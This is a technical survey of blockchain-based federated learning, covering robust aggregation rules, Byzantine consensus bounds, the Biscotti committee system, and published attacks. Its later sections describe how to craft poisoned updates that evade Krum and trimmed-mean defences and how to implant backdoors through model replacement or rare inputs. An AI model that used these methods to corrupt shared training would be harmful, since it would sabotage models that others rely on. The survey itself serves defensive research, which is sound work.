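# Blockchains and consensus mechanisms for checking contributions to collaborative machine learning

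## Collaborative training, poisoned updates and what a ledger can do

Blockchain-based federated learning lets several parties train one machine-learning model without pooling their data or trusting a single server to run the process. Each party trains on its own data and shares only an update, which is its proposed changes to the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A ledger, such as a blockchain, keeps track of the updates. It is an append-only record that many parties hold copies of, so nobody can alter a past entry unnoticed. The parties then decide, by vote or through a committee, which updates enter the shared model. Researchers have proposed such systems since about 2018, for groups as different as hospitals, drug companies and strangers on the internet.

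These designs respond to a weakness of ordinary federated learning, where any participant can send an update that damages the model and the server meant to catch it may itself fail or cheat. A consensus procedure can replace the server, but whether the parties agree on the right answer depends on how they test the updates.

### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name and its standard algorithm, federated averaging. A round t begins with a shared model w_t. A server picks some of the participants ("clients") at random and sends them the model. Each chosen client k trains it for a few passes over its own n_k examples and returns the altered model. The server then takes an average, weighted by how much data each client holds out of the total n:

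$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^{k}_{t+1}$$

Averaging the models comes to the same thing as averaging the updates and adding the result to w_t.

Suppose three clients have equal amounts of data and one model parameter stands at 0.50. Honest updates of +0.10, +0.12 and +0.11 average to +0.11, so the parameter moves to 0.61. If the third client sends −3.22 instead, the average becomes (0.10 + 0.12 − 3.22)/3 = −1.00 and the parameter moves to −0.50. A client that can guess the other two updates can calculate what to send to produce any average it wants. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no rule that combines updates linearly, as an average does, tolerates even one Byzantine participant. A Byzantine participant may deviate from the protocol in any way, including in concert with others. The weighting adds a smaller weakness,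 because the server never sees the data and has to trust the n_k each client reports.

### Ways to poison an update

A participant can poison an update through its data, for example by mislabeling some of its images and then running the prescribed training correctly. It can also skip the training and write the update's numbers directly, as the third client did above. A check that the training ran correctly would catch the second attack but miss the first. Keeping training data on participants' machines and off the ledger protects it only from outsiders, because a participant can always corrupt its own data. Al Mallah and López, in *Blockchain-based Monitoring for Poison Attack Detection in Decentralized Federated Learning*, make the broader claim that attackers cannot poison data kept this way.

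Attackers also differ in whether they want a model to be bad at everything or to make one particular mistake. In an example of the first kind, Al Mallah and López had one attacker, in a system of ten training nodes, send random numbers from the thirtieth training pass onward, and the model never converged. In *SecureBFL*, Vansnick, Collier and Mahmoudi (2025) tried both random and targeted poisoning on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, with 6 of 18 clients hostile and plain averaging. Accuracy fell from 84.49% to 17.12% under the random attack, but only to 75.51% under the targeted one. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, 15 hostile clients out of 45 left accuracy almost unchanged (50.43% against 50.37%). They attribute this to the number of classes. Overall accuracy alone cannot show whether the attack failed or caused too few errors to change the figure noticeably.

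A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen, such as images with a small mark. It leaves ordinary accuracy intact and is hard to test for without knowing the mark. *Blockchain-based Approaches for Secure Federated Learning*, a survey by de Souza, Camilo and colleagues, describes BlockFLA, a 2021 system that includes a backdoor test. However, BlockFLA's designers assume that the verifiers already know the pattern the attackers use.

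### Replacing the average

One repair is to stop averaging. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two substitutes. The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately and keeps the middle one of the submitted values. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops a fixed fraction of the values at the top and at the bottom, again for each parameter separately, and averages what remains. Given −3.22, 0.10 and 0.12, both return +0.10. Rules of this sort go by the name of robust aggregation. (Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, belongs here too, though it selects a whole update and does not work parameter by parameter.)

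Such rules limit the damage without removing it. With m machines holding n examples each, and a fraction α of the machines Byzantine, Yin and colleagues showed that for well-behaved (strongly convex) problems no method can push the error below the order of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

and that the trimmed mean gets there, up to logarithmic factors. Recruiting more machines shrinks the second term and does nothing for the first. They also warn that Byzantine machines which send only moderate values are hard to detect and can still cost a good deal of accuracy.

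The guarantee is weaker for large models. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), under milder assumptions about how gradients vary, the error of both rules grows with the square root of the number of parameters, while better estimators avoid that growth. For a model with 1.66 million parameters, the square root is about 1,290. This is a worst-case bound, but it means that the result of the three-client example can't be assumed to hold for large models. Honest workers must also be in the majority. *Tolerating Adversarial Attacks and Byzantine Faults in Distributed Machine Learning* (2021) gives the usual condition as n > 2f, where n here is the number of workers and f is the number of Byzantine ones.

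The proofs of Yin and colleagues also assume that every machine draws its data from the same distribution. In federated learning, however, the data are typically non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). Their make-up differs between participants, so honest updates differ too. McMahan and colleagues treat this as the normal case for phones, because each phone's data reflect one user's habits. Suppose that the third client is an honest hospital, the only one to have seen a rare disease, and that it sends +0.60. The average of the three updates would be +0.27, but the median is +0.12, which leaves out what the hospital learned about the disease. An attacker could also send +0.60, so the value alone does not show whether the sender is honest.

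Protecting privacy also makes updates harder to inspect. Updates can leak data. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple word-counting language model, where the non-zero entries of an update reveal exactly which words the user typed. The usual remedy is secure aggregation, a cryptographic procedure that reveals the sum of the updates but no individual update. In SecureBFL, each device splits its update into random shares that add up to the true value. A device with the update 0.10 might hand out 0.70, −0.25 and −0.35. Each device then adds up the shares it has received, and adding these totals together gives the sum of all the updates.

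However, nobody can compute the median of a group's updates from their sum, or tell which member spoiled it. Vansnick and colleagues test the combined model of a small cluster of devices, so rejecting that model also discards the honest devices' work. If 6 of 18 devices were hostile and clusters of three were drawn at random, on average fewer than two of the six clusters would have no hostile members.

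### What consensus guarantees

Consensus is a procedure by which parties, some of them dishonest, settle on one record or decision. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gives the classical statement of the problem. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and any of them, the commander included, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. With ordinary unsigned messages, this is possible only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal, so coping with f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals. Three generals cannot cope with one traitor, because a lieutenant who hears "attack" from the commander, and hears from the other lieutenant that the commander said "retreat", cannot tell which of them is lying.

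For this bound, Lamport and colleagues assume that messages arrive intact, that the receiver knows who sent them and that a missing message can be detected. If the generals can sign their messages unforgeably, the problem becomes solvable for any number of traitors, provided there is a known limit on how long messages take. Real networks are closer to the ones in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), where the limit exists but nobody knows it in advance, or where it holds only from some unknown moment on. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer showed that in both cases the requirement of 3f + 1 returns, even with signatures.

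Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, built a protocol for such networks and gave a short argument for the number. Of n machines, f may never answer, so the protocol has to be able to proceed after n − f replies. The silent machines may merely be slow, though, in which case f of those that did reply could be liars. Honest replies outnumber false ones only if n − 2f > f, that is, if n > 3f. Four machines can tolerate one traitor and twenty can tolerate six. (Robust aggregation, with its simple majority, could in principle bear nine among twenty. The two limits also count different people: one counts those who vote on the record, the other those who send updates.)

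All this counting assumes that each identity belongs to a different participant. Castro and Liskov also assume that machines fail independently, and they recommend separate administrators and even different software to make that assumption hold. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many participants. If a network has twenty honest nodes, an attacker needs only ten invented identities to make up a third of the total and break the bound.

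The direct defence is to close membership and have somebody vet those who join. De Souza and colleagues chose a permissioned blockchain so that the group can ban a malicious member, and *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) also proposes restricting participation by identity. Everyone must then trust whoever does the vetting. Systems with open membership, which anyone can join by generating a cryptographic key, cannot rely on bans because an expelled attacker can return under a new key. They usually tie influence to something costly, such as a stake of money that the others can confiscate.

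### Recording, deciding and judging

None of these theorems addresses whether the agreed value is good. Lamport and colleagues wanted to guarantee that a few traitors could not make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they found it hard to say precisely what a bad plan is and did not try to define one. They note that if a faulty sensor supplies meaningless readings, their algorithms can ensure only that all processors use the same one. Castro and Liskov likewise acknowledge that a faulty client can write garbage to a shared file and the replicas will store it consistently.

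Dwork and colleagues require that if all processors start with the same value, the consensus protocol must choose that value. In collaborative training, validators are the participants who test others' updates and vote on them. If a poisoned update fools every validator, a correct consensus protocol must therefore accept it.

The literature often conflates three tasks. The first is to record what each participant submitted, so that nobody can later deny or change it. The second is to reach a group decision, binding on everyone, about whether the submission counts. The third is to judge whether the submission is harmful. A ledger with a consensus protocol does the first two. In the earlier example, it can establish that client three sent −3.22 in this round and that the group voted to admit it. Somebody must test the update to find out that −3.22 ruins the model, and the protocol works equally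 well whether that test is good, poor or missing.

Some early designs had none. Al Mallah and López complain that the system of Preuveneers and colleagues, which puts model updates on the ledger, assures their integrity but not their veracity, and that Zhao and colleagues reject an update only when its signature is invalid. De Souza and colleagues keep the jobs visibly apart. Their blockchain holds the record, while a set of verifiers examines the updates by whatever method the group prefers, such as measuring the model's accuracy after the update. (Their prototype orders its entries with Raft, a protocol that copes with crashed machines and not with lying ones, so even its recording assumes some honesty.)

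The SecureBFL experiments show roughly how much the test of submitted models and the blockchain each contribute. A model passes the test if its loss, a measure of its error, is no more than 5% above that of the current global model and no more than 0.08 above it in absolute terms. Vansnick and colleagues ran this test on the blockchain and also on an ordinary central server. Under random poisoning on CIFAR-10, the server reached 81.83% accuracy and the blockchain 81.32%, against 17.12% with no test. Practically all of the improvement came from the test, and the blockchain version moved about six times as much data as the server version.

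Under targeted poisoning the blockchain version did better, 84.28% to 76.59%. But it also applied the test to clusters rather than single clients, so we cannot attribute the difference to the ledger. The test can also hurt performance when nobody is attacking. On CIFAR-100 without an attack, the server with the test reached only 34.83%, compared with 50.37% for plain averaging. The experimenters' explanation is that verifying individual models did not generalise well.

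### What goes on the chain

A judge needs the update itself, and updates are large. One image model that McMahan and colleagues tested, small by present standards, has 1,663,370 parameters, so an update takes 6.65 MB at 4 bytes per parameter. If twenty nodes each submit one update in each of 50 rounds, they produce 1,000 updates, or about 6.65 GB. On a blockchain, every node that keeps a full copy has to store all of it, and twenty full copies take up roughly 133 GB.

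The ledger can instead store only a hash of each update, a fingerprint that anyone can recompute from the update file. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte hash whatever the size of the file, so a thousand hashes take 32 kB.

Most designs therefore keep updates off the chain and record only a hash and a pointer to the file. De Souza and colleagues recommend this after measuring 13 to 16 transactions per second with models on the chain, on a platform that others had scaled to thousands. Li, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A Blockchain-based Decentralized Federated Learning Framework with Committee Consensus*, instead store whole updates on the chain. They concede that the burden is huge and let some nodes discard old blocks. Al Mallah and López put less on the chain than most designs. Each worker arranges the hashes of all its past updates in a Merkle tree, which combines them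 by repeated hashing into a single 32-byte root, and records only the signed root. An auditor can then request any past update and check that it belongs to the tree. For a worker with 50 past updates, this check needs about six other hashes.

A hash used in this way is a commitment that binds a participant to an update before anyone else has seen it. If the file is later produced and its hash matches, the auditor knows it is the file the participant committed to, and the signature and the position on the ledger show who committed to it and by what time. The match is no evidence that the participant trained at all, or on which data, or that the update is harmless. The hash also doesn't guarantee that the file will be produced. In the scheme of Al Mallah and López, the updates stay on the workers' own machines, and if a worker refuses to hand one over, the auditors cannot recover it from its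 32-byte hash.

A program running on the chain also cannot test updates using only their hashes. Two nearly identical updates have unrelated hashes, so the program cannot use the hashes to compute a median update or spot an outlier. The validators have to fetch the files, run the test on their own machines, and then write their report of the result to the chain.

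## Biscotti: committees that reject outlying updates

Biscotti is a peer-to-peer training system in which a small committee, different in every round, tests the other participants' updates and votes on them. Shayan, Fung and colleagues published the design in *Biscotti* in 2021, three years after a first preprint. They assume that nobody has a trusted set of test data, so the committee cannot measure whether an update improves the model and judges each one only by its distance from the others.

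### From local update to new block

Before training starts, a trusted authority sends every participant the first block of the chain. It contains the initial model, the number of rounds, the participants' public keys, the initial distribution of stake and a rule for changing it. It also contains commitments to the random noise vectors that each participant must generate in advance, one for every round.

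Each round then produces one block. A participant computes an update by training the current model on a small batch of its own data. The update could leak that data to the verifiers (Biscotti's name for validators), so the participant masks the update with noise that other participants supply.

A participant finds its noise suppliers with a verifiable random function, which takes a secret key and a public input, here the hash of the last block, and produces a random-looking number and a proof. Only the owner of the key can compute the number, but anyone with the matching public key can use the proof to check it. The participant maps the number onto a ring on which everyone owns a stretch proportional to their stake, and the owner of that spot supplies noise. Hashing the number again gives the next supplier.

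The noise has to come from others because Biscotti leaves it out when it adds the updates to the model. A cheat who chose its own noise could mask a poisoned update of −3.22 with +3.33. The verifiers would see a harmless +0.11, and −3.22 would go into the model. Nobody can tailor noise in this way if other people committed to it before training began. The verifiers can also check that a participant used the right noise, without seeing the bare update, because adding two values corresponds to multiplying their commitments:

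$$\mathrm{COMM}(\Delta w + \zeta) = \mathrm{COMM}(\Delta w)\cdot \mathrm{COMM}(\zeta)$$

Here Δw is the update and ζ is the noise.

Stake also determines who verifies. Everyone repeatedly hashes the last block's hash and maps the results onto the same ring, which gives one committee for the whole network. (Shayan and colleagues sometimes call this draw a verifiable random function as well, but their detailed description uses no secret key.) Nobody can predict the committee before the last block exists, but everybody knows who the verifiers are once it does.

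Each verifier collects a set number of masked updates, runs a test called Multi-Krum on them and signs the commitments of those that pass. If a majority of the verifiers sign an update's commitment, its owner splits the unmasked update into secret shares, much as devices do in SecureBFL, and distributes them among a second committee, the aggregators. The aggregators recover only the sum of the updates, although half of them acting together could reconstruct individual ones.

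The aggregators put the sum into a new block with the resulting model, the commitments, the verifiers' signatures and the new stakes. Any participant can check the sum by counting the signatures and multiplying the commitments. The verifiers, the aggregators and the participants whose updates are in the sum all earn stake.

Biscotti does not use a voting protocol like Castro and Liskov's, which Shayan and colleagues consider too restrictive for machine learning. They argue that competing versions of the chain should rarely arise, because the last block determines both committees.

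### How Krum scores an update

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, gives each update V_i a score:

$$s(i) = \sum_{i \to j} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2$$

The sum runs over the n − f − 2 updates closest to V_i, where n is the number of updates and f is the number of Byzantine updates that the rule should withstand. Krum returns the update with the lowest score. The proof requires 2f + 2 < n, so Krum needs at least five updates to withstand one attacker and seven to withstand two.

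Suppose that five participants send updates to a single parameter and that f = 1. Each score then counts the two nearest neighbours.

| Update | Two nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.11, 0.12 | 0.0005 |
| 0.11 | 0.10, 0.12 | 0.0002 |
| 0.12 | 0.11, 0.10 | 0.0005 |
| 0.15 | 0.12, 0.11 | 0.0025 |
| −3.22 | 0.10, 0.11 | 22.11 |

Krum returns 0.11. Biscotti's version of Multi-Krum keeps the n − f updates with the lowest scores, which here means all except −3.22.

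If the score counted the distances to all other updates, two attackers could defeat it. For example, if five honest updates run from 0.10 to 0.14 and one attacker sends −6.60, an accomplice can send −1.00, the average of those six. The average of a set of points has the smallest total squared distance to them, so the accomplice's update would be chosen. Krum ignores the most distant updates. The accomplice's nearest neighbours are honest updates more than one unit away, so its update scores worse than theirs.

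Multi-Krum rejects exactly f updates whether or not anyone is attacking. If the fifth participant in the table were the honest hospital from the earlier example, with its +0.60, Multi-Krum would reject the hospital. In Biscotti's default settings, each verifier examines 70 updates with f = 33, so it keeps 37. If 30% of the participants are hostile, about 21 of the 70 updates are poisoned, and at least 12 of the 33 rejected ones must be honest. Even with a perfect ranking, precision (the share of rejected updates that were poisoned) would be at most 64%.

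In their 2018 preprint, Shayan and colleagues claimed that Multi-Krum is guaranteed to filter out f malicious updates. In the 2021 version, they instead claimed a guarantee of convergence. Blanchard and colleagues had proved a weaker result than either. Krum may well select a Byzantine update, and their proof only limits how far such an update can lie from the true gradient, which gives the direction in which the model should move. They also assumed that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution and vary little compared with the size of the gradient.

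Blanchard and colleagues analysed a procedure that selects m updates instead of one by running Krum repeatedly and removing the winner each time. It requires 2f + 2 < n − m. Biscotti's defaults fail this condition, since the left side is 68 and the right side is 33. Biscotti also scores the updates only once, a shortcut that Blanchard and colleagues left unproven.

Later work partly filled this gap. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) proves robustness for a variant that counts one more neighbour and needs only f < n/2. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, present their result as the first proof for Multi-Krum, though their definition counts the same extra neighbour. They bound the squared distance between the rule's output and the average of the honest updates by a multiple of the variance of those updates.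 For n = 70 and f = 33, the multiple is about 54, which is a weak guarantee because f is so close to half of n. They also show that no rule can guarantee a multiple below 8.25 for these values.

### Results against mislabelled data

Shayan and colleagues ran Biscotti on 20 cloud machines in six regions. The default setup had 100 participants and three verifiers. One task was to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, using 60,000 training images and a model with 7,850 parameters. The other was to predict credit-card defaults using a model with 25 parameters. In both tasks, 30% of the participants trained on data they had deliberately mislabelled, with every 1 labelled as a 7 or every default as a non-default.

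Ordinary federated learning with no defence struggled to converge. Biscotti eventually reached about the same test error as federated learning without attackers, but it needed more rounds. This comparison measures the combined effect of Multi-Krum and the committee. Shayan and colleagues did not test a central server running Multi-Krum, so their results cannot show how much the committee itself contributed.

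The defence held until about 35% of the participants were hostile. On MNIST, the model misread 13% of the targeted digits when 30% of the participants were attackers, and all of them when 40% were. Exceeding f = 33 does not explain this failure, since 40% of 70 updates is only 28. One possible reason is that all the attackers trained on the same mislabelled data. Their updates would then resemble one another, and Krum favours updates with close neighbours. Attackers with a larger share of the stake also win control of the committee more often.

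The defence also depended on how many updates the verifiers saw. When they sampled updates from only 40% of the participants, a 30% attack succeeded completely. In these tests, the verifiers waited for everybody's updates and all drew the same random sample, which removed the effects of network delay. In normal operation, they take the first 70 updates to arrive. According to the 2018 preprint, attackers may race to supply most of the sample. If 30 hostile participants out of 100 all got in first, their updates would make up 43% of the 70, above the level at which the defence failed.

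Masking updates with noise also weakens the test, because the noise can hide the difference between a poisoned update and an honest one from the verifiers. The parameter ε measures the loss of privacy, and a smaller ε means more noise. Multi-Krum worked against 30% attackers at ε = 2 but lost its effectiveness at ε = 1 and below.

### When attackers control the committee

If hostile participants hold a majority of the seats, they can sign one another's updates whatever the Krum scores are. Suppose that they own a share s of the stake and that the draw picks k verifiers independently. The probability of a hostile majority is

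$$p = \sum_{i > k/2}^{k} \binom{k}{i} s^i (1-s)^{k-i}$$

Attackers control a committee of three verifiers when they hold at least two seats. With s = 0.3, this happens with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216, or in 21.6% of rounds. With 26 verifiers, they need 14 seats, and the probability drops to about 0.9%. These figures are slightly too high because the calculation allows one participant to hold two seats. For three verifiers drawn from 100 participants with equal stakes, the exact figure is 21.3%.

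Shayan and colleagues attribute the slow convergence in their 30% attack to this problem, since they used three verifiers. Training recovered because honest participants earned stake faster than the attackers, which raised their share from 70% to 87% during the experiment. When attackers hold the remaining 13%, they have a majority on a three-member committee in only 4.6% of rounds.

A repeat of the MNIST attack used 26 verifiers and 200 participants. This time, Biscotti converged in as many rounds as federated learning without attackers. The 2018 preprint gives only an upper limit for the share of targeted digits misread, 24.9% after the first five rounds, so the attack may still have had some effect.

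Biscotti uses 26 verifiers to keep the probability of a hostile majority below 1% per round in runs of 100 rounds. If the hostile stake stays at 30%, however, the chance of at least one hostile majority in 100 rounds is about 61%. The experiment with three verifiers suggests that later honest rounds can repair the damage from mislabelled data. Attackers who only want to keep honest updates out need just 13 of the 26 seats, because each update needs 14 signatures. The probability that they get at least 13 seats is about 2.5% per round.

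The attackers in these experiments always sent poisoned updates. More careful attackers could look up the committee as soon as the latest block appeared, train honestly when they were a minority of its members, and attack when they were a majority. The honest rounds would also earn them stake.

If the verifiers approved updates that should have failed Multi-Krum, other participants could not detect this from the ledger afterwards. The block would still contain valid signatures and a correct sum, so they would accept it. They could not rerun Multi-Krum themselves because the individual updates never go on the chain.

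### The price of a larger committee

Shayan and colleagues measured how the time per round grows with the number of verifiers, using 100 participants and keeping the other committees at three members each. The table lists their times beside the probabilities from the formula.

| Verifiers | Hostile majority at 30% stake | Seconds per round |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 36.9 |
| 5 | 16.3% | 44.8 |
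| 10 | 4.7% | 58.9 |
| 26 | 0.9% | 59.4 |

Much of the added time comes from disagreement between verifiers. Each verifier keeps 37 of the first 70 updates it receives, and these 70 differ between verifiers. With more verifiers, the number of updates that a majority accepts often falls below the 35 that a block should contain. The aggregators then wait until a 90-second limit runs out. Going from 10 to 26 verifiers adds little more time because the limit caps the wait.

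Enlarging the aggregators' committee slows each round more. Going from 3 to 26 aggregators raised the time per round from 36.9 to 96.6 seconds, since they all have to exchange shares. Verifiers and aggregators also submit no updates in the round in which they serve. With 26 of each, 100 participants would leave only 48 to train, too few to supply the 70 updates that each verifier needs, so the experiment with larger committees used 200 participants.

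In their main speed comparison, Shayan and colleagues used 200 honest participants with 26 verifiers, 26 aggregators and 5 noise suppliers for each update. Biscotti took 266.7 minutes to complete 100 rounds on MNIST, or about 160 seconds per round. Ordinary federated learning took 20.8 minutes, or about 12.5 seconds per round. Both models reached 92% accuracy. They describe Biscotti as 13.8 times slower, but the reported times give a ratio of 12.8.

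Most of this delay comes from protecting privacy. In runs with 100 participants and the small default committees, a round took 39.8 seconds, including 28.7 for secure aggregation and only 2.9 for verification. A group willing to show its updates to the verifiers and aggregators could keep the test and avoid much of the delay.

Model size is a harder limit. Shayan and colleagues could train models with up to 117,540 parameters before the system failed. That is about one-fourteenth the size of the 1.66-million-parameter image model that McMahan and colleagues used in 2016. Shayan and colleagues expect better-tuned time limits and less communication to allow larger models, but acknowledge that Biscotti does not currently scale to deep-learning models with millions of parameters.

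### What participants must trust

Biscotti has no central server during training, but everyone has to trust the authority that issues the first block, which sets each participant's initial stake. Shayan and colleagues suggest deriving these stakes from a data marketplace, a reputation score shared by the competing organisations, or a social network. If the authority grants stake to forty invented identities out of a hundred, the attacker behind them starts with more stake than Biscotti can tolerate. Weighting by stake prevents a participant from gaining influence by splitting into many identities later, but it cannot correct a bad initial distribution.

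Biscotti also assumes that honest participants hold at least 70% of the stake at all times. Updates stay private only if at least half of the aggregators are honest in each round.

Biscotti also makes an assumption about how data is distributed among participants. Shayan and colleagues note that Multi-Krum could reject updates from someone who has examples of only one class. They avoided this problem in their experiments by dividing the data uniformly, so they did not test Biscotti on the non-IID data typical of federated learning.

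The threat model is also narrow. It covers poisoning by mislabelled data and leaves out backdoors, gradient-ascent attacks (which compute the most damaging training examples) and attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. The last exclusion matters because Biscotti's rule is public, so an attacker can craft a poisoned update that stays close to the honest ones. Blanchard and colleagues assumed much stronger attackers, who know the rule and everyone else's updates and can work together. A group could replace Multi-Krum with any other test that works on updates alone, without changing the rest of Biscotti.

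Finally, Biscotti relies on past contributions as a guide to future behaviour. In the default settings, everyone starts with 10 units of stake, and each verifier, aggregator and successful contributor earns 5 more per round. A full block creates 205 units, so after five rounds the newly earned stake exceeds the initial 1,000 units. This rule never takes stake away, so a participant whose poisoned update fails the test loses only the chance to earn 5 units in that round.

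An attacker can therefore train honestly to build up stake and then attack the other participants. Thirty hostile participants who always submit first could increase their share of the stake. They would supply 43% of the updates that the verifiers examine, and if all honest-looking updates are equally likely to pass, they would receive about 43% of the stake awarded to contributors.

Shayan and colleagues recognise that a participant could do this. They assume that large stakeholders will stay honest because they keep earning stake and receive a monetary reward for it at the end of training. That gives no reason for honesty to a competitor who would gain more from a ruined model. In the 2018 preprint, they left it to future work to design a stake mechanism that could withstand such an attack.

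## Poisoned updates that look normal

A committee can count every vote correctly and still admit a harmful update, because attackers can make harmful updates resemble honest ones. Researchers have published several such attacks since 2019, and designers of defences now use them as standard tests.

### Room inside the honest spread

Suppose ten participants each send an update to one parameter. Eight are honest, but their data differ, so they send −0.20, −0.10, 0.00, 0.10, 0.12, 0.22, 0.32 and 0.42, which average 0.11. The other two are attackers who want to limit the parameter's increase, and both send −0.09. The average of all ten updates is 0.07, so the parameter moves about a third less than it should. The honest updates' deviations from their average cancel out, but the attackers both push the same way and can do so in every round.

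Even if a validator knew the honest average, 0.11, any distance threshold that rejected the attackers would also reject half of the honest participants. The attackers are 0.20 from that average, and four honest updates are farther away. A real validator might instead measure from the median of all ten updates, 0.05. The attackers are 0.14 from the median, and a threshold that rejects them also rejects five honest updates.

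Attackers who want to do more damage must take a greater risk of being rejected. If both attackers sent −0.18, the average would fall to about 0.05, but a validator who knew the honest average could reject both updates while wrongly rejecting only two honest ones. If the honest updates had ranged only from 0.10 to 0.12, two attackers who stayed within that range could have lowered the average only from 0.11 to 0.108.

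### Three attacks that became tests

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that attackers can hide harmful updates within the normal variation between honest ones, even when all participants draw their data from the same distribution. Honest workers train on different random samples, so their updates to each parameter vary by some standard deviation σ. The corrupted workers all submit the same update, which differs from the average by a small multiple z of σ on every parameter. They can estimate the average and σ from their own data, so they don't need to see the honest workers' data, and they don't need to know the aggregation rule either.

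The bias is small on each parameter, which helps to explain why Krum fails to reject it. If a model has d parameters and honest updates deviate independently on each, the squared distance between two honest updates is on average 2dσ². The squared distance between the biased update and an honest one is

$$(1 + z^2)\, d\sigma^2$$

For z below 1, the biased update is closer to the honest updates than they are to one another, so Krum tends to select it. Baruch and colleagues measured the harm by applying the bias to all workers at once, which has the same effect as a rule that selects the biased update in every round. With z = 0.5, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 59.6% to 28.4%.

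In the attack, 20% of the workers were corrupt and z was 1. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped by 66% under Krum, 45% under a version of the trimmed mean and 28% under plain averaging. These must be relative drops, since accuracy started at 59.6%. Plain averaging lost the least because the honest majority diluted the bias, but it has no defence against a single extreme update.

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) presents attacks designed for particular aggregation rules. In each round, the attackers work out which way each parameter would move without them, then choose updates that push it as far as possible in the opposite direction. Attackers with "full knowledge" know the data and models of every participant, while those with "partial knowledge" know only the data and models on the devices they control. Both normally know the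 aggregation rule too, although attacks designed for one rule also worked on others to varying degrees.

In the main experiments, the attackers controlled 20 of 100 devices and the data were non-IID. Fang and colleagues gave the server an advantage by supplying the number of compromised devices. The table shows the share of MNIST digits that a neural network misclassified. In label flipping, the compromised devices mislabelled all their training examples.

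| Rule | No attack | Label flipping | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Median | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Label flipping had no effect on a model protected by Krum, but the tailored attack ruined it. Biscotti's success against mislabelled data therefore does not show how well it would resist an attack designed for Multi-Krum. Fang and colleagues also point out that their attacks do not contradict the proofs for the median and the trimmed mean, because those proofs limit the error only up to a constant factor, which can be large in practice.

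*Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) compares attackers by whether they know the rule and whether they see the honest updates. Its Min-Max attack doesn't require knowing the rule. The attacker moves an update as far as possible in a harmful direction while keeping its distance from every honest update within the largest distance between any two honest updates. In the example with ten participants, this would allow any value from −0.20 to 0.42. Attackers who cannot see the honest updates compute substitutes from their own data.

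Shejwalkar and Houmansadr ran all three attacks on CIFAR-10 with 50 participants, 10 of them malicious. With Multi-Krum and no attack, the model reached 67.6% accuracy. When the attackers could not see the honest updates, the attack of Fang and colleagues lowered accuracy by 11.2 percentage points, *A Little Is Enough* by 19.7 and Min-Max by 31.7. Against plain Krum on MNIST, Min-Max lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points. In further tests on two datasets, all the attacks did more damage as the differences between participants' data grew.

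Validators can catch more of these attacks by considering many parameters together. A bias that is small on each parameter may still stand out this way, because the attackers all deviate in the same direction. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's own defence, Divide-and-Conquer, finds the direction in which the updates vary most and discards those that lie farthest along it. Multi-Krum, the best of the older rules on this CIFAR-10 task, lost up to 36.8 points to the strongest attack. Divide-and-Conquer lost at most 6.1, even to an attack designed against it. However, its guarantee assumes that honest participants have similarly distributed data. If they don't, the updates may vary most between an unusual hospital and the rest, and the defence may discard that hospital's honest updates.

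### Backdoors

All these attacks lower the model's overall accuracy, so participants can tell that something is wrong, but a backdoor leaves no such sign. An attacker who only trains on backdoored examples achieves little, because averaging cancels most of its contribution and later training soon erases the rest. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) overcame this with model replacement, in which the attacker enlarges its update to outweigh everyone else's, so the shared model has the backdoor after a single round.

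Model replacement works best when training is nearly finished, because the honest updates are then small. If ten participants have equal weight and the nine honest updates cancel out, an attacker who wants to move a parameter by 0.05 has to send 0.50, which is conspicuously large. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier findings that limiting the size of updates and adding a little noise largely stops the attack. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) considers model replacement less realistic than a backdoor that several participants build up gradually.

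Small updates can carry a backdoor too. With 12 of 51 workers corrupt, Baruch and colleagues trained one into a model while keeping every parameter within 0.2 standard deviations of the average. On MNIST, the model then assigned the attackers' chosen label to images with a bright square in the corner at least 99.9% of the time under Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan, which combines the two. Accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 96.1% to about 95.3%.

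Wang and colleagues built their attack on rare but ordinary inputs. In one example, they trained a CIFAR-10 model to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. These planes do not appear in the standard training or test images, so honest updates do little to correct the error and an accuracy test does not reveal it. The attackers can follow the prescribed training procedure exactly and change only their data. In a stronger version of the attack, they also keep their model within a fixed distance of the shared one.

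Wang and colleagues report that the attack succeeds when 0.5% to 1% of participants are malicious and can get past Krum, Multi-Krum and limits on update size, though they do not claim it defeats every defence. They also found that attempts to filter out the attackers removed honest participants with unusual data.

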